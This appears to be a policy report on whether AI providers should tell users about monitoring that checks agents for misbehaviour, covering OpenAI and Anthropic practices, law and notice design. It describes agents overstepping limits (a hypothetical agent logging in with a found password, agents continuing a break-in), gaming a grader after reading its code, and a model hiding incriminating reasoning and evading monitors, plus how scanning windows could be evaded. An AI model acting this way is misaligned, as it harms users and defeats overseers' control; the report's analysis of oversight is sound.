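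It is less clear whether Anthropic looks for the model's misbehaviour in consumers' Claude sessions. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that the June retention rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic therefore has the stored sessions it would need to look for misbehaviour over time, but this doesn't prove that it does. However, the automated check on Claude in Chrome's actions partly monitors the model.

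### The purposes named in consumer documents

OpenAI's US privacy policy of 10 September 2026, updated a week after Astra's release, says that OpenAI monitors to prevent misuse. If an agent deletes a folder its user wanted to keep, nobody has misused anything. OpenAI could argue that protecting its services includes controlling its own models, but few readers would infer that.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy allows it to use flagged chats for "AI safety research", which could include studying how Claude misbehaves. But a reader would probably take that phrase to mean researchers running experiments, not software that monitors her agent as it works and can interrupt it.

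OpenAI names the purpose on a help page. *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* (undated) tells Astra users that a system may stop a conversation if the agent seems to have misinterpreted their instructions in cases such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. The explanation is clear and specific, and there appears to be no comparable page for Claude's consumers. Judging by its title, though, most people will find the page only after OpenAI has interrupted them.

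The wording is also rather mild, because a user who reads about misinterpreted instructions will imagine a misunderstanding. OpenAI's launch post described the same system as a check for "unauthorized behavior", which could include an agent that understood a restriction and tried to get round it.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, also undated, gives developers a similar explanation, with some useful warnings. The system can miss problems and flag legitimate work, so OpenAI advises developers to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for important actions. OpenAI also tells them that its ability to monitor and stop a task depends on how their software connects to the model. This qualifies the launch announcement, and a business that read only the announcement might rely too heavily on OpenAI to catch a misbehaving agent.

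### A coding agent tries to get round a permission

Suppose the administrator uses Codex, running on Astra, to tidy the scripts that install her employer's software. She tells the agent not to touch the live server. The agent can't complete a test without that server, finds a colleague's password in an old file and tries to log in with it.

If the agent asks for permission to act outside its sandbox, Codex can pass the request to a second agent, which considers what the user wanted and how much damage the action could do. OpenAI separates the two roles because an agent trained to finish a task may treat an approval step as an obstacle. But an agent that already has a working password may be able to use it without asking. The misbehaviour monitor may recognise that pattern and pause the session, but it runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each step in advance, so the agent may already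 have logged in.

The administrator may then see a request to review what happened. She can open the findings and compare the explanation with what she intended. She may have information the monitor lacked, for instance that her colleague had lent her the account that morning. OpenAI says only that users "may be asked" to review the action.

OpenAI's launch post mentions no separate notice to the company that pays for the account, so her employer may not find out about the login. If the administrator closes the session and says nothing, her colleague won't know to change the password. If the server held customers' data, the firm might also have to investigate a possible data breach, which it can't do without knowing about the login.

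By then, OpenAI's software has processed her instructions, the agent's actions and perhaps the password itself. The company learns that its model may have ignored a restriction, which it will want to correct in later versions. Its developer documentation states that a flag doesn't establish that the user broke a policy or that the agent disobeyed. This describes an uncertain alert fairly, but it isn't a promise to keep the flag out of later decisions about her account.

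What each of them learns depends on how she reaches the model.

| How she uses the agent | What she learns | What her employer learns | What the provider learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on Astra | She may get a request to review the action, with an explanation | OpenAI's launch post promises no separate notice | The result of an automated check; OpenAI has not said whether staff may read the session |
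| Her employer's own tool, built on Astra through the API | The task stops; she sees the reason only if the tool displays it | The explanation in the error message | The same |
| Her employer's own tool, built on Claude with EFS | Nothing, unless her colleagues tell her | A Safety Case with the type of harm and the flagged transcripts' identifiers | An alert without the text |

On a personal Codex account, she would get the same request to review but would have no security team to help her understand it.

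The same login could also trigger OpenAI's checks for cyber misuse, because from outside it looks like an attack by the administrator. She would then see a different notice, which OpenAI says doesn't by itself mean she has broken a rule either. The difference still matters to her, because the first notice is a request for her to judge the agent, while the second means that her own request is being checked by software.

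EFS makes it easier to blame a user for what her agent did. A Safety Case about unauthorised access could fit either the administrator or her agent, and security staff used to looking for insider threats may suspect her first. The Safety Case doesn't contain the instruction not to touch the server, which they would have to find to clear her. An employer that adopts EFS should therefore tell its staff that an alert may concern the agent, and let them explain a session before anyone draws conclusions.

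### Does the law require notice?

No regulator or court appears to have ruled on whether users must be told about monitoring that looks for the model's misbehaviour. The answers below apply general privacy and consumer protection rules, and are less certain where those rules depend on what users expect.

| Legal system | Must the provider tell users? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| US | Probably not, unless its silence makes another statement misleading | Moderate |
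| EU | Yes, in its general privacy information | High for the monitoring itself; moderate that "security" is too vague a description |
| UK | Yes, for nearly the same reasons | High for the monitoring itself; moderate for the wording |
| Canada | Probably, though implied consent may be enough | Fairly low |

In the US, a provider that says it monitors all content has already disclosed the most intrusive part, so also looking for the model's misbehaviour probably doesn't make that statement deceptive. The risk would be much greater if the provider had said that it checks sessions only for abuse, or that no person would read them, and then let staff open sessions to study the model. Wiretap law adds little risk unless the model runs inside another company's assistant and a court decides that studying the model's mistakes serves the provider's own purposes.

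The GDPR's rules on notice apply whether or not the provider suspects the administrator, because the provider uses her data either way. As a stated purpose, "preventing misuse" doesn't describe a check on whether the model followed instructions, and "security" is probably too vague.

European law is otherwise less strict about this monitoring than about monitoring for crimes by users. Checking that an agent does what its user asked is close to the service she is paying for, so it should be easier to justify. A flag about the model also isn't an accusation that she committed an offence, so it avoids the special restrictions on data about criminal offences. The provider would lose both advantages if it used the flag against her, and it would need a further justification for keeping her session to train later models.

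The provider doesn't have to send a separate legal notice each time the monitor runs. The Digital Services Act's duty to explain restrictions probably doesn't apply to a precautionary pause, because the provider isn't accusing the user of breaking its terms.

Britain's wider exception for detecting crime hardly helps a provider avoid telling users, because a general statement that it checks its agents' behaviour does not warn criminals.

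Canadian law is harder to judge. The federal law's exception for investigations does not apply well when the provider suspects nobody. After their findings on human trainers, the regulators might also be reluctant to assume that users understand this monitoring. But implied consent seems easier to justify for a check that protects users from their own agents than for training.

### Should providers tell users anyway?

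The user has the most to lose if an agent misbehaves, and the provider may not share her view of what is serious. When OpenAI tested its July monitor, one of the incidents it missed involved a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on a machine. The command timed out before it took effect, and OpenAI judged the incident to be of low severity. A user with a day's unsaved work on that machine might have judged it more severe. Unless the provider tells her about such incidents, she can't check for damage, restore a file or decide to stop using the agent.

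The user can also help correct the agent. In the Slack and GitHub case, the model had two conflicting instructions, and the person who set the task could have said immediately which one took priority. OpenAI's monitor caught everything employees had reported, and cases they hadn't, so users may add little to detection. They contribute mainly by explaining what they meant, which a provider can learn only by asking them.

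Monitoring for the model's misbehaviour is as intrusive for users as monitoring for their own. A reviewer who opens a session to find out why an agent disobeyed will read the same private e-mails as one looking for a fraudster. A provider might argue that notice is unnecessary because nobody suspects the user. That does make the monitoring less threatening, but the reviewer may still come to suspect the user if it isn't clear who was responsible.

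False alarms are a better reason to limit what users are told. OpenAI warns that its monitor may interrupt legitimate work, including tasks that have been running for a long time. If users get too many warnings, they will learn to click "continue" without reading them. A provider can avoid most of this by telling users about flags that interrupt a session or lead a human reviewer to open it, and leaving out the many weak signals that its software dismisses. It should also tell users about any harm it discovers later, even if the session has ended.

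The strongest objection to telling users is that models may learn from what providers publish. During the Hugging Face incident, some agents read the public paper and code for the test they were taking. They concluded that the grader would check how they had found an answer as well as whether it was correct. Many kept working on the break-in although they had obtained the correct answers days earlier. OpenAI says its version of the grader had no such check, so the agents were wrong, but information about the test had still changed their behaviour for the worse.

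Astra gives some further reason for caution about disclosing exactly what sets off an alert, because a model that can evade monitoring could use that information. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the company's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded. However, Astra was also less likely to break safety restrictions in the first place, and the tests don't show that it would try to evade monitoring without being told to.

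This is a good reason to keep exact rules and thresholds private, but not to hide the monitoring itself. OpenAI has already described its monitoring on several public pages that a model with web access can read. The agents in the Hugging Face case reacted to details of how a test was scored, and users don't need that kind of detail to understand what happens to their data.

Two or three sentences, shown when someone first starts an agent, would be enough: "Software checks what your agent does and may stop it if it seems to go beyond your instructions. To do this, the software reads your session, including files and screenshots. Our staff may read the session if the software finds a serious problem." The last sentence would have to match when the provider's staff really do read sessions, which OpenAI has not yet explained for Astra.

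## How much can a provider disclose without helping people evade detection?

Providers' best reason for revealing little about monitoring is that attackers can read their help pages too. Social media companies have long had the same worry. In *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), a study of moderation workers, one participant said that companies fear "bad actors who game their systems". *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (2023) describes how some platforms use shadowbanning, secretly silencing a user because the platform's owners expect people to get around an open ban.

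But attackers can learn a lot by experimenting. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) analysed 12,612 chat messages from 94 users of the gaming platform and found that people reworded blocked messages and gradually worked out what the filter would let through. Keeping a filter's rules secret therefore slows evasion more than it prevents it.

Knowing the detection rules doesn't always make them easy to evade. *Cross-National Information Attacks* (2026) studied nearly two decades of online influence campaigns aimed at South Korea. The rhetorical cues that exposed the trolls were also associated with greater visibility, so a troll who dropped them might reach fewer people. By analogy, someone using an agent to attack a server can disguise the request but still has to break into the server.

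### What each disclosure gives away

Whether disclosure helps an attacker depends on what the provider discloses.

| Information | What the user gains | What an evader gains |
|---|---|---|
| That monitoring exists | A chance to keep private material out of the session | Almost nothing, since serious attackers already assume it |
| Its purposes | She knows whether the software is checking her, the model or both | Little, since the provider already publishes its rules |
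| The data it covers | She can close a tab or disconnect a mailbox first | A little, since he could do part of the work elsewhere |
| Who may read | She can decide whether to enter a client's secrets | Almost nothing |
| How long data is kept | She knows how long a stored session remains a risk | A limit on how far back the software can compare text |
| The consequences | She can prepare for a suspension and appeal | Little from a general list, more from instant notice of every flag |
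| Error rates | She can judge how seriously to take a flag | Little from an overall rate, but rates for each type of harm could reveal weak spots |
| Exact triggers | She can avoid some false flags | Instructions for rewording his requests |
| Time windows | She can judge whether the storage is justified | A schedule for spacing out his requests |

The secrecy argument is weak for the first five items, and providers already publish many of them. Even Anthropic's *Data retention policy* for its Slack app gives the retention periods for flagged sessions and classifier scores. OpenAI would struggle to argue that publishing a comparable period for flagged ChatGPT conversations would endanger its safeguards.

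Providers can also safely publish a general list of consequences. OpenAI discloses in its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra that it can make the model refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. This could explain why the administrator's agent has stopped helping with routine security work, but she is unlikely to look for the explanation in a technical document.

Telling users immediately about individual flags is riskier, because an attacker could try one wording after another to see which ones get flagged. A provider can't avoid this risk when it blocks a request, since the block reveals that something triggered it.

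Disclosing error rates for each type of misuse is riskier than disclosing overall rates. Zhang and colleagues have published overall detection and false-positive rates for Anthropic's self-assessment system. If Anthropic also revealed, for example, that the system missed half of all fraud but almost no malware, the disclosure would help fraudsters more than ordinary users.

Providers have the strongest case for secrecy when it comes to exact triggers. Users also lose little when a provider withholds them, because they can usually act on the category of a block alone. If the administrator learns that a cybersecurity check stopped her session, she can explain her job or verify her identity without knowing which phrase triggered the check.

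### The length of Anthropic's scanning window

When Anthropic announced its customer-held monitoring in September, it didn't give the length of the "rolling window of traffic" that the software analyses. Anthropic might want to keep the length secret because attackers who knew it could work faster without being detected. Suppose an attack takes 40 related requests, and the software raises an alert if it sees five of them within one window. An attacker who knows this threshold can avoid an alert by sending four requests per window. If he also knows that the window is seven days, he can send a batch each week and finish in about nine weeks. If he knows only that the window can't exceed 30 days, he has to wait a month between batches to be sure of avoiding an alert, and the attack takes about nine months. By then, the target may have fixed the weakness or cancelled the stolen password.

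Anthropic has already revealed the probable maximum length of the comparison window by publishing its 30-day retention period, since the software can't compare deleted text. Keeping the exact length secret therefore hides only how much shorter than 30 days the window is. If it is the full 30 days, secrecy gains Anthropic very little.

Customers have a good reason to want to know how far back the software looks, since they bear the risk of storing the logs. If it looks back only three days, Anthropic would find it hard to explain why customers must keep unflagged sessions for 30 days.

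Anthropic could publish a minimum window, such as "more than a week". Customers would learn that the software uses a substantial part of what they store, while a cautious attacker would still have to plan for 30 days. Anthropic has made a similar partial disclosure before, reporting after a one-year delay that it received "0-99" US national security demands for 2024. It could also give the exact window to an outside auditor, who could confirm publicly that the monitoring needs 30 days of data.

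### Which notices do people remember?

A provider can disclose everything that is safe to disclose and still leave users uninformed if it puts the information where they are unlikely to look. *Bolder is Better* (Ebert, Ackermann and Scheppler, 2021) tested this with 2,274 people from a German online panel, who thought they were giving feedback on a new fitness app. Each person was randomly shown a privacy notice of fewer than 60 words in one of three places, or no notice, and later answered eight questions about what the app did with their data.

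The researchers subtracted the score that people without a notice achieved by guessing.

| Where the notice appeared | Correct answers above guessing, out of 8 | Extra time spent in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Behind a link | 0.09 | Almost none |
| At the bottom of screens about related features | 1.10 | About 2 to 3 seconds |
| On a screen of its own | 2.24 | About 8 to 11 seconds |

Only 16 of the 652 people offered the link (2.5%) clicked it. A separate screen worked about twice as well as notices beside the related features, which the researchers had expected to work best. Even with the separate screen, people gave only about two more correct answers than those who guessed. The notice's placement and how intrusive the practice was together explained about 12% of the variation in scores.

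People who saw no notice tended to assume the app treated their data well. Their guesses averaged 2.80 correct answers when researchers scored them against privacy-friendly practices and 1.35 against intrusive ones. This tendency fits users' surprise at Project Lily.

Companies also have a commercial reason to put disclosures behind links. When an app disclosed intrusive practices on a separate screen, people trusted it 1.33 points less on a six-point scale than people who saw no notice. Putting the same information behind a link had no measurable effect on trust.

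A policy's length matters too. In one earlier experiment that Ebert and colleagues summarise, people remembered more from a policy of about 300 words than from one of about 2,000. In another, only 26% of participants opened a 7,977-word policy, and they spent an average of 74 seconds on it, though it takes more than 28 minutes to read.

Ebert and colleagues had participants use a fictional fitness app on a computer and measured what they remembered a few minutes later, not whether they changed their behaviour. The researchers also didn't test when a notice should appear, but they cite research on app permissions which found that timing matters a great deal.

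### What suits an agent that runs for hours?

An agent that works unattended needs a different approach from a fitness app, because the user may not be there to see a banner that appears in the third hour. She should see the main notice on a separate screen before her first session. She should see it again when she connects a new source, such as a mailbox, because the agent can then read other people's messages. If the notice appeared before every session, she would probably learn to dismiss it.

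If the provider pauses the agent, it should alert the user by e-mail or on her phone and leave an explanation in the session record. The Santa Clara Principles, content-moderation standards written by civil-liberties and digital-rights groups, include a rule that notices should be in a durable form that users can still open after losing their account. An explanation available only in the ChatGPT or Claude app would not meet this standard, because a banned user may not be able to open the app.

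### Which figures do providers publish?

The Santa Clara Principles, first published in 2018 and expanded after a consultation in 2020 and 2021, say companies should report how many posts and accounts they act against under each rule, and how many appeals succeed. The Principles also say companies should publish the accuracy of their automated systems and explain the main criteria those systems use. Companies should give users a reason for each action, but may make exceptions, such as for spam or malware, if their rules state those exceptions.

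Publishing a system's criteria could reveal what triggers it, but the Principles elsewhere call for only a "high level understanding" of how automated decisions work. A provider could meet that standard by naming the types of harm it looks for.

Twelve major platforms, including Google, endorsed the first version of the Santa Clara Principles, but very few followed through, according to the Principles' *Toolkit for Social Media Companies*.

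Anthropic publishes more than a user might expect. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of the year, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. But it doesn't separate bans for dangerous use from bans for using Claude in unsupported countries. Without the breakdown by rule that the Principles require, readers can't tell how many bans followed a safety flag.

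Anthropic gives more detail about child sexual abuse material. Of its 15,079 reports in that period, 12,614 came from matching known files and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material. A provider can therefore break results down by detection method without revealing how to evade detection.

The page gives no error rates for the classifiers and no counts of flagged sessions, sessions read by staff, or reports made to the police. OpenAI publishes its child-safety reports but gives no ban figures on its moderation page. The missing totals would be little use to an attacker. Knowing that staff read 40,000 sessions last year, for example, wouldn't help him stop staff from reading his.

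Even full compliance with the Principles would leave a gap, because the groups wrote them mainly for social media posts, many of which anyone can read. Their metrics cover the actions that companies take. Reading a private agent session is itself an intrusion, so providers should also report how many sessions staff opened and then cleared.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires some of these figures, including indicators of how accurate automated moderation is. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published reports for 2025. But Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall within the law, from May to December, so its data can't provide an error rate for the whole service. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* comments on data the company publishes in a standard format. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under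 New DSA Rules* explains that platforms' earlier reports used incompatible formats, which made meaningful comparison almost impossible.

### Can anyone check a promise of limited access?

A provider may promise that only a few approved people can open a session, but the user can't see who opens it. *SoK* (2023), a review of content moderation for encrypted messages, defines transparency to include whether users can verify that a system works as described. Each of the three main ways to check a promise about access leaves gaps.

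If Anthropic's access log for business data is as tamper-proof as the company says, an auditor can use it to establish whether a reviewer opened a particular session through the approved system. The log doesn't prove that nobody reached the data another way, such as through a backup. It also doesn't show whether the reviewer had a good reason to open the session, which someone has to judge by comparing the log entry with the flag.

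A company that holds its own encryption key can make its stored sessions unreadable by withdrawing the key. But the model has to process readable text to answer a request, and holding the key doesn't prove that nobody copied the text at that point. A record of each use of the key may not prove it either, because automated scans also need to decrypt the data. Willing advises buyers to also ask about metadata and safety signals, since a provider may keep these even if it can't read the prompts.

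Outside auditors can inspect staff permissions, test whether the access log misses anything, and examine the triggers and time windows that a provider can't safely publish. But the provider usually pays for the audit, which covers only a limited period and the systems that the auditor examines. A clean result doesn't rule out that someone misused their access at another time.

Few users can count on such an audit. EU law requires one every year for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to the accounting firm KPMG, which notes that two companies had not published their first reports by December 2025. Anthropic calculated that it was well below that threshold in the six months to 31 October 2025. Any outside check on who reads Claude sessions will therefore probably happen only if Anthropic chooses to have one or a regulator investigates.

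### A model notice for an agent session

The following 59-word notice is within the length that Ebert and colleagues tested. It is for a hypothetical consumer service that keeps flagged sessions for up to two years, as Anthropic does, and uses contractors for quality review, as OpenAI does.

> Software checks everything your agent sees and does, including screenshots and other people's messages, for misuse and unauthorised actions. Staff may read flagged sessions, which we keep for up to two years. Contractors may read other sessions to improve models unless you opt out. We may stop the agent, close your account or alert the police to danger.

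| Line | Why it belongs in the notice |
|---|---|
| Software checks... | It names both purposes of the monitoring without revealing any triggers. |
| That includes... | Users may not expect the provider to receive this material. They can close a tab or choose not to connect a mailbox. |
| Staff may read... | A user with confidential work needs to know that a mistaken flag could expose it, and for how long. |
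| Contractors may read... | It separates quality review from safety review and names the outside readers. The opt-out switch should be on the same screen, because few people follow links. |
| We may stop... | These consequences could cost users their work or their account, or bring police to their door. |

The screen should link to a fuller page that gives the reporting threshold, the appeals process and how long classifier scores are kept. A business using customer-held monitoring would need different wording because its own security team would read the flagged sessions.

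When the session ends, its record should show whether a check paused the agent. If a staff member later reads the session and clears it, the provider should add that to the record. The provider should also explain that staff may have read a session even if the record has no such entry, because an investigation may still be open. If the record showed open investigations, attackers could check it to find out whether anyone had noticed them.
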